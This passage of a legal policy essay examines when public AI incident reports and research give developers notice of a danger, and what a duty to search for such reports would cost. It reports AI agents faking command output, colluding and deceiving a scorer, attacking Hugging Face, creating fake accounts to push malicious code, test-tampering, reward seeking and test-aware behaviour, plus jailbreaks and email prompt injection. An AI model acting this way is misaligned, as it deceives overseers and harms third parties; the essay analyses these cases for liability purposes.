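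That result calls for caution. The lead author works for a company that insures AI, the analysis has only three annual data points, and the researchers consider their incident index a weak measure. The index combines actual injuries with allegations and with misuse that companies prevented. The researchers also suspect that journalists report a smaller share of incidents as AI becomes routine, which would make the ratio fall even if the technology had not improved. A lower ratio would also not show whether the worst incidents were becoming more severe.

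The posts about scheming suggest the opposite, but they are just as hard to interpret. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 incidents in the first month of their study and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. The number of posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest in the subject probably does not explain the whole increase. However, companies released several new coding agents during those months, and people gave agents more work. The researchers could not tell whether each agent had become more likely to misbehave or there were just more agents.

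### What an entry, or its absence, can prove

A database entry can show that somebody publicly reported a failure, which is often enough for a plaintiff to start an argument about notice. The plaintiff must still check when the report became public. Allmendinger and colleagues compared the date a database gave for an incident with the date the harm began, where they had both. The database date was typically 117 days later, and for a quarter of these incidents it was at least 485 days later. An event that happened before the plaintiff's injury may therefore have become public only after the injury.

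Lawyers should also count events instead of entries. The 77 OECD entries on self-harm contained only three separate individual cases, though the number of entries might look like overwhelming evidence of a pattern. A jury should hear the correct number, even if three cases might still be enough when people have died.

An entry cannot show how common a failure is. Learned Hand's formula uses the probability of an injury, which can't be calculated from a database that doesn't record how many people used the product safely. If one chatbot has 12 entries and 100 million users, and another has three entries and 100,000 users, the second has 250 times as many entries per user. Large companies whose products are popular in English-speaking countries will tend to have long lists of incidents, even if their products are safer than their competitors'.

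The developer's own records are a better source for the rate of failure, because the developer can count conversations and test a sample of them. It may also know of failures that no journalist has heard about, as OpenAI's count of more than 80 losses of control suggests.

A developer that searches three databases and finds no entries has not shown that the danger was unknowable. The search may be evidence that it took some care, but the failure could still have appeared in a research paper or on social media, or a reasonable test could have revealed it. The search alone would therefore not meet the burden of proof that New Jersey places on manufacturers in strict liability failure-to-warn cases.

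The absence of entries means more for some failures than for others. Suppose a failure has injured 20 people in separate incidents. If the database records 26% of such incidents, the chance that it contains none of the 20 is only about 0.2%. If it records 1.6%, the chance is about 72%. Fatal crashes attract police, regulators and reporters, so a car company might be somewhat reassured to find no reports that a widely used driving system had caused any. The chatbot company should be much less reassured to find no reports of patients whose chatbots had agreed that they should stop taking their pills.

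## When a report about one model is notice about another

Most of the reports a developer finds will be about another company's model. Whether the developer should have taken such a report as a warning depends largely on how broadly the lawyers describe the failure. In one of Abungu's examples, an AI agent that controls household appliances turns on an electric stove while the resident is asleep, starting a fire that burns the resident. The resident's lawyers will argue that everyone knew AI agents sometimes do things nobody asked for, and the developer's lawyers will answer that no agent had ever started a fire this way. Both statements may be true. Abungu notes that Matthew van der Merwe and his co-authors think it is unclear how courts will decide which injuries were unforeseeable, so two judges could disagree about the same accident.

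Whether public reports made a failure foreseeable also depends on how broadly the failure is described. Researchers described models gaming their tests years ago, so almost any later cheating was foreseeable under that description, but almost no failure has happened before if the description specifies the model, the task and the injury. Abungu's broad categories may be enough for a judge to let a case go to the jury, but jurors need a narrower description to decide whether the developer was careless. How narrow it should be depends on how often a failure in one model recurs in others, and why.

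### Jailbreaks

A published jailbreak is easier to check than most failures because the attack is usually a piece of text, which another developer can try on its own model the same day.

The cause is often easy to identify too. Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of agents' failures into system factors (such as training and design), contextual factors (such as the task and the tools available), and cognitive errors (such as misunderstanding a request). They apply these categories to prompt injection, a related attack in which someone hides instructions in material an agent will read. The system factor might be poor filtering of what the agent reads, and the contextual factor might be a web page with the hidden instructions.

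The attack on Microsoft's 365 Copilot agent worked through an email. Any company whose agent reads email from strangers is exposed in the same way and may have the same weakness in its filtering, so the report gives it good reason to check. A company whose chatbot reads only what its own user types has much less reason.

Success rates also matter. Suppose researchers try a jailbreak 100 times on each of three companies' models, and it works 90 times on the first, 40 times on the second and twice on the third. A fourth company cannot tell from this how often the jailbreak would work on its own model, but it knows that the weakness affects more than one product. If the jailbreak had worked only on the first model, the fourth company would have less reason to worry.

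A jailbreak's high success rate may also come from testing a model without its usual protection. Many commercial products use classifiers, separate programs that screen for dangerous requests or answers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says it is standard to test hacking ability without the safeguards that come with released models. A jailbreak that defeats an unprotected model is a strong warning to a company that offers its model in that form, but a company that screens every request would first have to check whether the attack also gets past its classifiers.

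### Agents with impossible tasks

It is harder to tell whether one company's problem with reward hacking is also another's. The most detailed evidence comes from the attack on Hugging Face. Two staff members of METR, an independent AI evaluation organisation, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining what its agents had done. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent each other.

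According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The benchmark's creators estimate that this is impossible for about 30% to 40% of the targets.

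Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found they could leave messages in a shared software store. Within hours, they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task.

The agents could have submitted those flags and received perfect scores. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and wrongly believed that a scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, so they spent the next few days looking for ways to deceive it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. In at least 96 transcripts, an agent had faked the recorded output of commands, although the examples METR found were small trials.

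The behaviour appeared in two models, but both came from OpenAI. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public. METR had agreed not to examine how training produced the behaviour or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

Other reports suggest that the problem is not limited to one company. The Decoder reports that METR had separately documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, and that Anthropic's agents had also escaped from test environments to cheat. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) presents escapes as a problem for AI labs in general.

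People who use coding agents will sometimes ask for things that cannot be done, so another developer could learn from METR's findings to check whether its own agent admits this or interferes with the test. The check is fairly easy, because it needs only a set of tasks with no solution.

Repeating METR's study would be much harder because OpenAI has deactivated the research model, and even METR could not run its own experiments on it. The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read most of the transcripts. They found that it made frequent mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them. METR's account is therefore a good reason for other developers to test their own agents, but weak evidence of how often those agents would cheat.

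### Whether the same training produces the same fault

Reinforcement learning may be the common cause of alignment failures in different models. All the leading developers use it, and a model trained this way might learn to score well with whatever grades its work instead of doing what its users want. If so, a finding about one developer's model would be a warning to all of them.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 model. They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders prefer a certain coding style, while another party, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The researchers then compared how often each copy used the style:

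*grader gap* = *use of the style when graders prefer it* − *use of the style when the other party prefers it*

If the first copy uses the style 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A gap near zero means the model favours neither side.

The versions of o3 came from successive stages of a training run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from the early versions to the late ones, while the gaps between other parties stayed small. In one honesty test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it needed the tool to finish its task. Whether the model kept its promise depended much more on what it believed graders rewarded in the late version than in the early one. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports the increase on "some coding and alignment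 tasks", so the effect was not universal even within o3.

The results for other models are mixed. Højmark and colleagues also measured two models that Redwood Research had deliberately trained to reward-hack. The one based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The one based on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 changed far less, apparently because it had not learned to reward-hack as thoroughly.

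vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, then tried to repeat the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This was one person's project for a training course, and it does not show that the o3 result was wrong. But it is evidence against the simple claim that reinforcement learning always makes a model seek reward.

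*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) offers a way to explain such differences. It applies the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes the average of a trait in a population. In the simplest case, each of a model's answers either has a trait or lacks it. Let *p* be the share of answers with the trait, *r*₁ their average reward and *r*₀ the average reward of the others. The pressure on the trait is then proportional to

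*p* × (1 − *p*) × (*r*₁ − *r*₀)

A trait can therefore spread even if nobody meant to reward it. In the paper's simulation, traits that tended to accompany high rewards became more common, and those that accompanied low rewards became rarer. A trait that never appeared in an answer could not change.

Suppose three developers use the same learning algorithm to train coding agents:

- The first developer's agent tampers with its tests in 10% of answers. Tampering earns an average reward of 0.9, and honest answers earn 0.5. The pressure is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.036, so tampering spreads.
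- The second developer's agent also starts at 10%, but a better grader catches most tampering, which earns only 0.2. The pressure is 0.1 × 0.9 × (−0.3) = −0.027, so tampering declines.
- The third developer's agent never tampers to begin with. The pressure is zero, whatever the grader would have rewarded.

The variety of a model's training may also matter. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, describes a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many situations, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a simplified mathematical model. If both papers are right, a company that trains a general-purpose agent on thousands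 of different tasks has more reason to worry about the o3 result than one that trains a model for a single job.

A plaintiff should therefore have to show more than that both companies used reinforcement learning. The strongest link would be that both rewarded the same shortcut. The papers on flattery are linked to the chatbot company in this way, because it also rewarded its model using users' ratings. A developer is also in a good position to judge whether a paper's finding applies to its model, because it knows how it trained the model.

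### Different models in the same test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed data leaving one of its test systems and reviewed 122 runs of a single hacking challenge. The accident made it possible to compare several models on the same task. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations across ten of those runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

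Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about 21%. If the two counts cover the same runs, the other models did this in one of 79, or about 1%. A developer of one of those models could fairly say that a report about Mythos 5 would have greatly overstated the danger from its own model.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations that recreated the challenge. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were not real people. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. These problems were most prominent in Mythos 5, but other companies' models showed similar results.

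The recurrence is a reason for other developers to check their own models. Because the rates differ, each developer has to test its own model to decide what to do next. An expensive precaution that is worthwhile for a model that attacks in 21% of runs may not be worthwhile for one that attacks in 1%.

A reassuring test result may be misleading, however. AISI (2026) found that newer Claude models attacked less often but were more likely to say that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from this awareness. If better training fixed the fault, the report about Mythos 5 has little bearing on its successors, but if the newer models behaved well because they recognised the test, they might still attack in ordinary use.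 A developer that cites a clean test result in its defence should therefore show that it checked for signs that the model knew it was being tested.

Developers can also object that these failures occurred in unusual conditions. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, and acknowledged that its choices had partly enabled the behaviour. METR thought that similar safeguards would probably have blocked many of the actions in the Hugging Face attack. The versions of o3 in the reward-seeking study had received no safety training. None of these results shows how often a finished product would misbehave for an ordinary customer.

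But a model's belief that it is in a simulation is a weaker excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, because Mythos 5 often had invalid reasons for believing it was in one. A model that wrongly decides during a test that its targets are fictional could make the same mistake in deployment.

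Sometimes the fault another company needs to know about is in the test itself. Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. The same outside partner had built all four evaluations. Any other developer using that partner's tests had good reason to check whether they were connected to the internet, even if its model had little in common with Claude.

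### A test with four factors

Courts already ask whether earlier incidents are substantially similar to the one before them. For a report about another company's AI model, they could make that comparison by considering four factors:

1. **The same kind of failure.** The description should be only as broad as a single test or precaution could cover. "Models game their tests" does not tell a developer what to do. "Coding agents tamper with their tests when they cannot complete a task" tells it to try impossible tasks and protect the test files.
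2. **A shared cause.** The two models should have a relevant feature in common, such as a flawed reward, the same underlying model or the same source of untrusted input. It is not enough that both companies used reinforcement learning.
3. **A comparable setting.** The agents should have had similar tools, instructions and safeguards. A failure in an unprotected research model is weaker notice to a company whose product has strong protections.
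4. **Reproducible evidence.** Other researchers should be able to repeat the test. Results from several companies' models count for more than one result from a model that nobody else can use.

The court should describe the failure from the report alone before comparing it with the injury. A lawyer who already knows how someone was hurt can nearly always find a phrase that covers both the reported failure and the injury. Starting with the report limits this hindsight, although lawyers will still argue about the wording.

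A court should require the first two factors before it treats a developer as knowing about the danger. If either is missing, the report would not have pointed to the right precaution, or the developer would have had no reason to think its own model needed it. If the other two factors are weak, the grade of notice should be lower, so that the developer has to test its model but does not have to assume the fault is there.

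The second factor would be too strict if plaintiffs had to prove the exact cause. Ezell and colleagues point out that even OpenAI had difficulty explaining why its GPT-4o update had made the model so flattering. Plaintiffs should only have to show that a reasonable developer would have thought a shared cause likely. If the cause is unknown, the developer should still run a check that takes little effort.

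In the first of two invented pairs of events, a university team gives 500 impossible programming tasks to coding agents from each of three companies. All three companies had rewarded their agents for passing automated tests. The agents rewrite the tests in 12% to 30% of attempts and report success. The team publishes its tasks, and a second team gets similar results.

A year later, a fourth company sells a coding agent that it trained with the same kind of reward. A manufacturer uses the agent to repair software for insulin pumps. The agent cannot fix a fault, so it rewrites the test that would have revealed the fault. A pump gives a patient too much insulin, and she is hospitalised.

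In the second pair, a newspaper reports that a chatbot on a storytelling app told a woman to throw away her blood pressure pills. The app's owner explains that an employee had instructed the chatbot to play a healer who despised doctors, then deletes the character and publishes none of its conversations. The later event is the case of the man with the heart medication, whose chatbot agreed with him because its developer had trained it on users' ratings.

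| Factor | Coding agents that rewrote tests | Chatbots that endorsed stopping medication |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of failure | Yes. Protecting the test files would have prevented both. | Only in outcome. Removing the healer character would not have stopped the flattery. |
| Shared cause | Yes. Both companies rewarded agents for passing tests that the agents could change. | No. One chatbot followed an employee's instruction, and the other had learned to agree with users. |
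| Comparable setting | Yes. Both agents were repairing software and could edit the tests. | No. One chatbot was playing a fictional character, and the other was answering as itself. |
| Reproducible evidence | Yes. A second team got similar results from the published tasks. | No. The owner deleted the character and released no conversations. |

The paper on coding agents never mentions insulin pumps, but it would still be strong notice to the fourth company if a reasonable developer would have found it in time.

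The newspaper story looks much more like the later injury, since both chatbots encouraged someone to stop taking medication. It is still poor notice, because the owner's explanation gave other developers good reason to think their own chatbots were unaffected. Without that explanation, the chatbot company would have had more reason to ask its own model about blood pressure pills, and might have discovered the flattery.

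## What a duty to search would require and change

A developer can compare a report with its own model only if someone at the company has read it. If no one has, the outcome of a lawsuit may depend on how hard the law expected the company to search for reports. Courts or lawmakers could set that expectation at any of five levels, and the choice can change the date of notice by months.

### Five standards applied to one timeline

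Suppose that a company trained its chatbot on users' ratings, and that the chatbot agrees too readily with people who want to stop taking their medication. Four things happen in 2027:

- On 10 January, researchers post a paper showing that this training method produces the fault.
- On 5 March, an incident database publishes an entry about another company's chatbot, which had the same fault for the same reason.
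- On 20 May, a user complains that the company's chatbot told her she could stop taking her blood thinners. A support worker thanks her and closes the complaint without telling the engineers.
- On 15 June, a man who has stopped taking his heart medication on the chatbot's advice goes into hospital. The company hears about it the same day.

| Standard | What the law would treat the company as knowing | Date of notice | Days before the injury |
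|---|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | What its people recognised as a danger | 15 June | 0 |
| Reason to know | What a reasonable company would have concluded from the information that reached it | 20 May | 26 |
| Reasonable search | What a month-end sweep of incident databases would have found | 31 March | 76 |
| Official list | Every entry on a list kept or adopted by a public authority | 5 March | 102 |
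| Imputed literature | Everything in the accessible research | 10 January | 156 |

The company would have had actual knowledge on 20 May if the support worker had recognised the complaint as a sign of danger. Her mistake does not help the company under the reason-to-know standard, because a reasonable company would have trained her to pass such complaints on.

The date for the official list applies only if a public authority has adopted the database. If the database is private, like the AI Incident Database, that standard gives no notice before the injury.

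The month-end sweep misses the January paper because it covers only databases. If the company added research papers to the sweep, the date of notice would move from 31 March to 31 January. If it instead searched the same databases every week, it would have notice by 12 March. A court deciding whether a search was reasonable should therefore consider which sources the company searched before considering how often it searched them.

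The simplest standard to apply is to treat a company as knowing everything in the published literature, since the court needs little more than a paper's publication date. But the company would then be treated as knowing about a paper on the day it appeared, before even a diligent engineer could have read it. The asbestos makers that courts held to an expert's knowledge had decades to read the research. For AI, a court would probably have to allow some time for reading and testing.

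An earlier notice date helps the injured man only if the company could have used the extra time. If retraining the chatbot takes 60 days, notice on 31 March leaves enough time but notice on 20 May does not. But the company could have added a warning or changed the chatbot's instructions within a day or two of the complaint. The choice between those two standards therefore matters most when no quick remedy would have worked.

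### Europe's commitment to read outside reports

The clearest existing duty to search for AI failures is in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but a developer that signs it can use it to show compliance with the AI Act with less paperwork and more legal certainty than by other means, according to Sidley's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, while Meta declined.

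Commitment 9 in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* commits signatories to check what others have published about serious incidents, including news stories, police reports, social media posts, academic research and entries in incident databases. Signatories must also tell users and the companies that build on their models how to report an incident. The commitment sets no search frequency or number of items to read, and requires only resources that suit the severity of the incident and the model's part in it.

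This reading is meant to help a signatory find serious incidents involving its own models, a narrower purpose than the list of sources suggests. A signatory would not have to report a newspaper story about a rival's chatbot. Other parts of the Code cover more than a signatory's own models. To analyse a systemic risk, signatories gather information that does not depend on any one model, and the suggested methods include literature reviews and incident databases. They must also update their safety report to the EU's AI Office if something materially undermines their reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable, such as a serious incident or near miss involving "a similar model".

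Once a signatory becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident, it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. If these were the only obligations, a company could avoid them by not looking for incidents. The commitment to review outside sources largely addresses this problem, because a signatory that did not look would break that commitment.

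The independent experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only about five to 15 providers would have to follow these rules. They also warned that the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations might soon cover hundreds of models unless the Commission changed it. Enforcement of the underlying rules was due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Code would probably never apply to a small company with a chatbot trained on users' ratings.

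An American court would not have to treat the Code as a standard of care. But a plaintiff could use it as evidence that searching is feasible, particularly against a company that had promised a regulator it would read research papers and incident databases. The Code would be weaker evidence of what a ten-person company should do.

### Search duties in other industries

Drug companies have one of the most demanding search routines. The Food and Drug Administration requires a company with an approved drug to promptly review reports of side effects from any source, including the scientific literature and unpublished papers. The company then has 15 days to report a reaction that is serious and unexpected. Under European guidance, companies should search widely used medical databases at least once a week. A weekly search of AI research would have found the January paper by 17 January.

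A drug is easier to search for than a fault in a chatbot, because a drug has a name and case reports nearly always contain it. AI researchers usually call flattery "sycophancy", so an engineer who searched for "flattery" could miss most of the papers. A reasonable AI search therefore needs somebody who knows the field's vocabulary, and a court should hesitate to blame a company for missing a paper that described the fault in unusual terms.

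The US Consumer Product Safety Commission applies a rule called "imputed knowledge" when it decides whether a company should have reported a dangerous product (Code of Federal Regulations, 2019). The Commission treats a company as knowing what a reasonable person in its circumstances would know, including what it would have learned if it had taken due care to find out whether complaints and "other representations" were true.

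That wording comes close to the reason-to-know standard, because it starts with information the company has received. The regulation also lists information that companies should study, such as lawsuits, consumers' complaints, and reports from independent laboratories, government agencies and other firms. Another provision mentions scientific studies. The information to be studied may include material the company "reasonably should have obtained" about the product's use abroad, which goes slightly beyond what it has received. But the rule does not require a company to read every journal article on the hazards its product might pose.

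Under the regulation, information should ordinarily reach the chief executive or the employee responsible for reporting within five days. An investigation should take no more than ten days unless the company can justify a longer one, and the company must report within 24 hours of having enough information. Weekends and holidays do not count. If these periods ran consecutively from the complaint on Thursday 20 May, the company would have to finish investigating by 11 June and report by 14 June, the day before the injury.

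The Safety Commission wrote these rules for physical goods, and it is doubtful that they cover a chatbot. They also concern reports to a regulator, not damages for an injured person. Even so, a court could borrow the idea of a deadline for passing a warning from the support desk to someone who understands it. Presumed knowledge can also lead to penalties. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), a "knowing" violation of the consumer-safety law includes one that a reasonable person would have known about after taking due care.

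Software security is a closer comparison, because public reports of flaws are numerous and companies can often install a fix immediately. In March 2017 the Department of Homeland Security warned the credit bureau Equifax about a serious flaw in Apache Struts, a program that Equifax used. Equifax's security team told staff to install the fix within 48 hours, but nobody checked that they did. Attackers used the flaw to steal data on about 147 million people. In 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle with two federal agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and the states.

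Equifax had received the warning, so the case did not test whether a company must search for one. The FTC went further in January 2022, after researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool used in a huge number of products. It warned companies in general that it would use its full legal authority against those that failed to take reasonable steps to protect consumers' data from Log4j or similar known flaws. After that, a company could hardly have defended itself by saying that nobody had notified it directly. But the warning described how the agency meant to enforce the law, and no court had approved that reading.

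The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also keeps an official list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. The agency adds a flaw only if it has a standard identifying number, there is reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and a clear remedy exists. In 2021 the agency ordered civilian federal agencies to fix newly listed flaws, usually within two weeks. The order did not bind private companies, though the agency urged them to follow the list.

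An AI list with the same entry requirements would be short and easy to check, which would largely answer the complaint that developers have too much to read. It would also be hard to fill, because AI failures have no common numbering system and a company may need to retrain its model rather than install a patch. A list that accepted failures only after people had been hurt would miss many of the test results that could have prevented the injuries. Companies might also stop reading anything else, especially if the law protected those that had dealt with every entry.

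### Shavell's model of liability and learning

A rule that requires too much reading wastes money that a company could have spent on making its product safer. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) analyses this problem with an economic model. In the model, a party that might injure others does not know how dangerous its activity is, but can find out before deciding how careful to be. If it finds out, it can take expensive precautions when the danger is great and cheaper ones when it is small. If it does not, it must choose one level of care for both cases.

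Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, set out the arithmetic in a later version of the model. If a precaution costs *x*, the chance of an accident with that precaution is *p*(*x*), and an accident would cause damage *d*, then the expected total cost is

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *d*

An ignorant party chooses the *x* that is best for average damage, while an informed party chooses the best *x* for the damage its own activity would cause and so has a lower expected total. This reduction is the value of the information to society, and a search is worthwhile if it costs less than that.

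Under strict liability, the party pays for its precautions and for all the harm it causes. Its costs are then the same as society's, so it will search whenever the search is worthwhile, and nobody has to decide what it should have read.

Negligence is more complicated. Bajtelsmit and Thistle report Shavell's conclusion that the result depends on the version of the rule. If the court judges a party's care without asking whether it should have informed itself, the party may learn too little or too much. If the court judges the party's care as though it had learned whatever was worth learning, the incentives are right. That is a strong argument for the reasonable-search standard, provided that courts can tell roughly which searches are worth their cost.

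Negligence liability can also encourage too much searching. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite an argument by Shavell and Louis Kaplow that a party that meets the standard of care escapes all liability, so information may be worth more to that party than to society. Suppose a fix would reduce expected harm from $2 million to $500,000, and the company would otherwise have been liable for the full $2 million. By learning about the fix and making it, the company saves $2 million, while society avoids only $1.5 million of harm because the remaining $500,000 falls on the victims. In practice, a plaintiff has to show that the fix would have prevented the injury, which should remove much of the extra incentive to search.

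Insurance can discourage a company from investigating its product. A company that stays ignorant can insure against the average risk, while one that investigates may discover that its product is dangerous and expensive to insure. Bajtelsmit and Thistle found that, when insurance is available, learning about a risk can leave a party worse off under either strict liability or negligence. They note that insurers commonly renew policies every year and can raise premiums after a bad claims record, so insurance does not completely remove the incentive to investigate.

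Bajtelsmit and Thistle's version of the model also makes the generous assumptions that information is free, courts make no mistakes and every injurer can afford to pay for the harm. A small AI company could go bankrupt after one serious injury, so it would have less reason to search than the model predicts.

### What a search costs and what it is worth

In a hypothetical example, a large developer collects 500 new items a month from incident databases, research sites and the news. If a reviewer spends six minutes on each, the reading takes 50 hours a month. At $100 an hour, that costs $5,000 a month, or $60,000 a year.

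In any year there is a 10% chance that the search turns up a hazard the developer would otherwise have missed. Fixing the hazard costs $300,000 and avoids $2 million of expected harm. The expected gain is

10% × ($2,000,000 − $300,000) = $170,000

After paying for the search, society is $110,000 better off.

A small developer reads the same 500 items but has far fewer users. Its fix would cost $50,000 and prevent $200,000 of harm, so the expected gain is only $15,000. If an AI system sorted the items for a tenth of the price, the search would cost $6,000.

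| Developer and method | Cost of the search | Expected gain before that cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, human review | $60,000 | $170,000 | $110,000 gain |
| Large, AI triage | $6,000 | $170,000 | $164,000 gain |
| Small, human review | $60,000 | $15,000 | $45,000 loss |
| Small, AI triage | $6,000 | $15,000 | $9,000 gain |

The result for the large developer is fairly robust, since its human review would still pay for itself if the chance of finding a hazard were only about 3.5% a year. The small developer's review would need a 40% chance, or 4% with AI triage.

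On these numbers, imputing knowledge of the whole literature to the small developer would do little to make it read more. If it does not search, it expects to pay $20,000 a year in damages (10% of $200,000). Searching by hand and fixing what it found would cost $65,000. It would therefore keep paying the damages, and the standard would amount to strict liability for any published danger. That might be a fair way to compensate victims, but a court that wanted strict liability could adopt it openly, without pretending that the company had read the paper.

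The table assumes that AI triage finds everything a person would. If it missed 60% of the hazards, the small developer's expected gain would fall to $6,000 and the search would only break even. The large developer can tolerate fewer misses because it could afford human review instead. Using AI saves it $54,000, but it loses more than that if the AI misses more than about 32% of the hazards. A court might reasonably accept AI triage from a small company and expect a large one to have people read more of the items.

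Testing may also cost more than reading the reports. Suppose that ten of the 500 items each month justify a $1,000 test of the developer's own model. The tests would cost $120,000 a year, turning the large developer's $110,000 gain into a $10,000 loss. It would break even at about nine tests a month. A court that counts only the cost of reading reports will therefore underestimate the burden of a duty to search, although a developer with automated tests might run them for much less than $1,000 each.

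### How the duty would differ between companies

A duty to search would mainly change how large AI laboratories share information internally, since their staff already read research and write much of it. A researcher may have read the January paper while the team running the chatbot had never heard of it, much as Equifax's security team knew about a flaw that remained unfixed elsewhere in the company. The researcher's knowledge might count as the company's, in which case the plaintiff would not need constructive notice. A laboratory should therefore name somebody to receive relevant findings and give that person the authority to delay a release.

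A small company should start by searching for the methods it uses. Before it began, the company in the timeline could have spent $800 on an eight-hour search for papers on training with users' ratings. Repeating that search every three months would cost $3,200 a year, far less than reviewing 500 miscellaneous items a month. If a targeted search costs this little, the small developer's $45,000 loss from human review is a poor reason for not searching at all.

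Small companies could also share the work. Hemel (2016), in *Tort Law as a Public Good*, observes that an industry can fail to adopt a worthwhile precaution because no single firm gains enough from investigating it. Ten small developers that shared one $60,000 review would pay $6,000 each, the same as for AI triage. The European Medicines Agency already searches the literature on several hundred common active substances and shares the side effects it finds with the companies that sell them. An AI safety institute or trade association could do the same for common training methods.

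A company's size is an imperfect guide to how much it should search. Twenty people can run a chatbot with ten million users, and the harm a fix would prevent depends on the number of users. The EU's Code lets small and medium-sized companies give less detail in their safety reports and may exempt them from some reporting commitments. A court should give more weight to the number of people at risk than to the company's size.

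Open-weight developers publish their models' weights, so anybody can download and run the models. After release, the developers usually cannot see how people use the models, and public reports may be their main source of information about failures. But they can do less about the failures they learn of. If the large developer's $300,000 fix reached only 40% of the copies in use, it would avoid $800,000 of harm instead of $2 million. The expected gain would fall to $50,000, less than the $60,000 cost of the search.

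The law should therefore expect an open-weight developer to search most thoroughly before release. Afterwards, the developer could still post a warning on the model's download page, which takes almost no effort. It should also monitor the places where people who modify the model discuss it. The Code suggests software repositories, public forums and social media as sources for this.

Companies that deploy someone else's model have the opposite difficulty. A pharmacy chain that uses a purchased model in its customer-service chatbot knows what its customers ask but may not know how the supplier trained the model, so it cannot tell whether a paper about users' ratings applies. It should look for reports that name the model and for failures in similar uses, such as giving advice about medication. It should also read the supplier's system card and ask the supplier to forward warnings.

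When the pharmacy chain finds a fault, it can change the chatbot's instructions or restrict the subjects it discusses, but only the supplier can retrain the model. Similarly, under the consumer-safety rules, a shop that did not make a dangerous product can meet its initial duty to report by writing to the manufacturer and sending the Safety Commission a copy. Forwarding a report to the supplier would be a sensible minimum for a company that deploys AI, but the company should not let its chatbot keep giving dangerous advice while it waits for a reply.

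### Records of a reasonable search

Kmart's lack of inspection records hurt it in court, and a developer that kept no record of its searches would have the same problem. A useful record of each search would include:

- the date, the sources, the exact search terms and the number of results
- copies of the relevant items as they appeared that day, since editors later change database entries and authors revise papers
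- the decision on each relevant item, the reason for it and the name of the person who made it
- any test of the company's own model, with the version tested and the full results
- the date on which the finding reached someone who could change the product

The reasons are the most important part of the record. A short record of the sweep on 31 March might read "chatbot entry, not relevant". That would show that somebody had seen the warning, but not that they had thought about it. A longer record might note that the company also trains on users' ratings, that its own chatbot endorsed stopping medication in 14 of 200 test conversations, and that the head of engineering received the results on 2 April. If the company then fixed the fault, this record would be excellent evidence of care.

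AI triage needs extra records because nobody reads most of the rejected items. The company should keep the system's instructions and version, and have a person check a random sample of what it rejects. If the system rejects 450 of 500 items each month, checking 50 of those takes five hours a month and costs $6,000 a year. The small developer would then spend $12,000 on its search and still come out $3,000 ahead. If the checks found no mistakes in 600 items over a year, the company could honestly say that its search was reasonable. It could not say that it had missed nothing, because up to about 0.5% of the rejected items, or roughly 27 of 5,400, could still be relevant.

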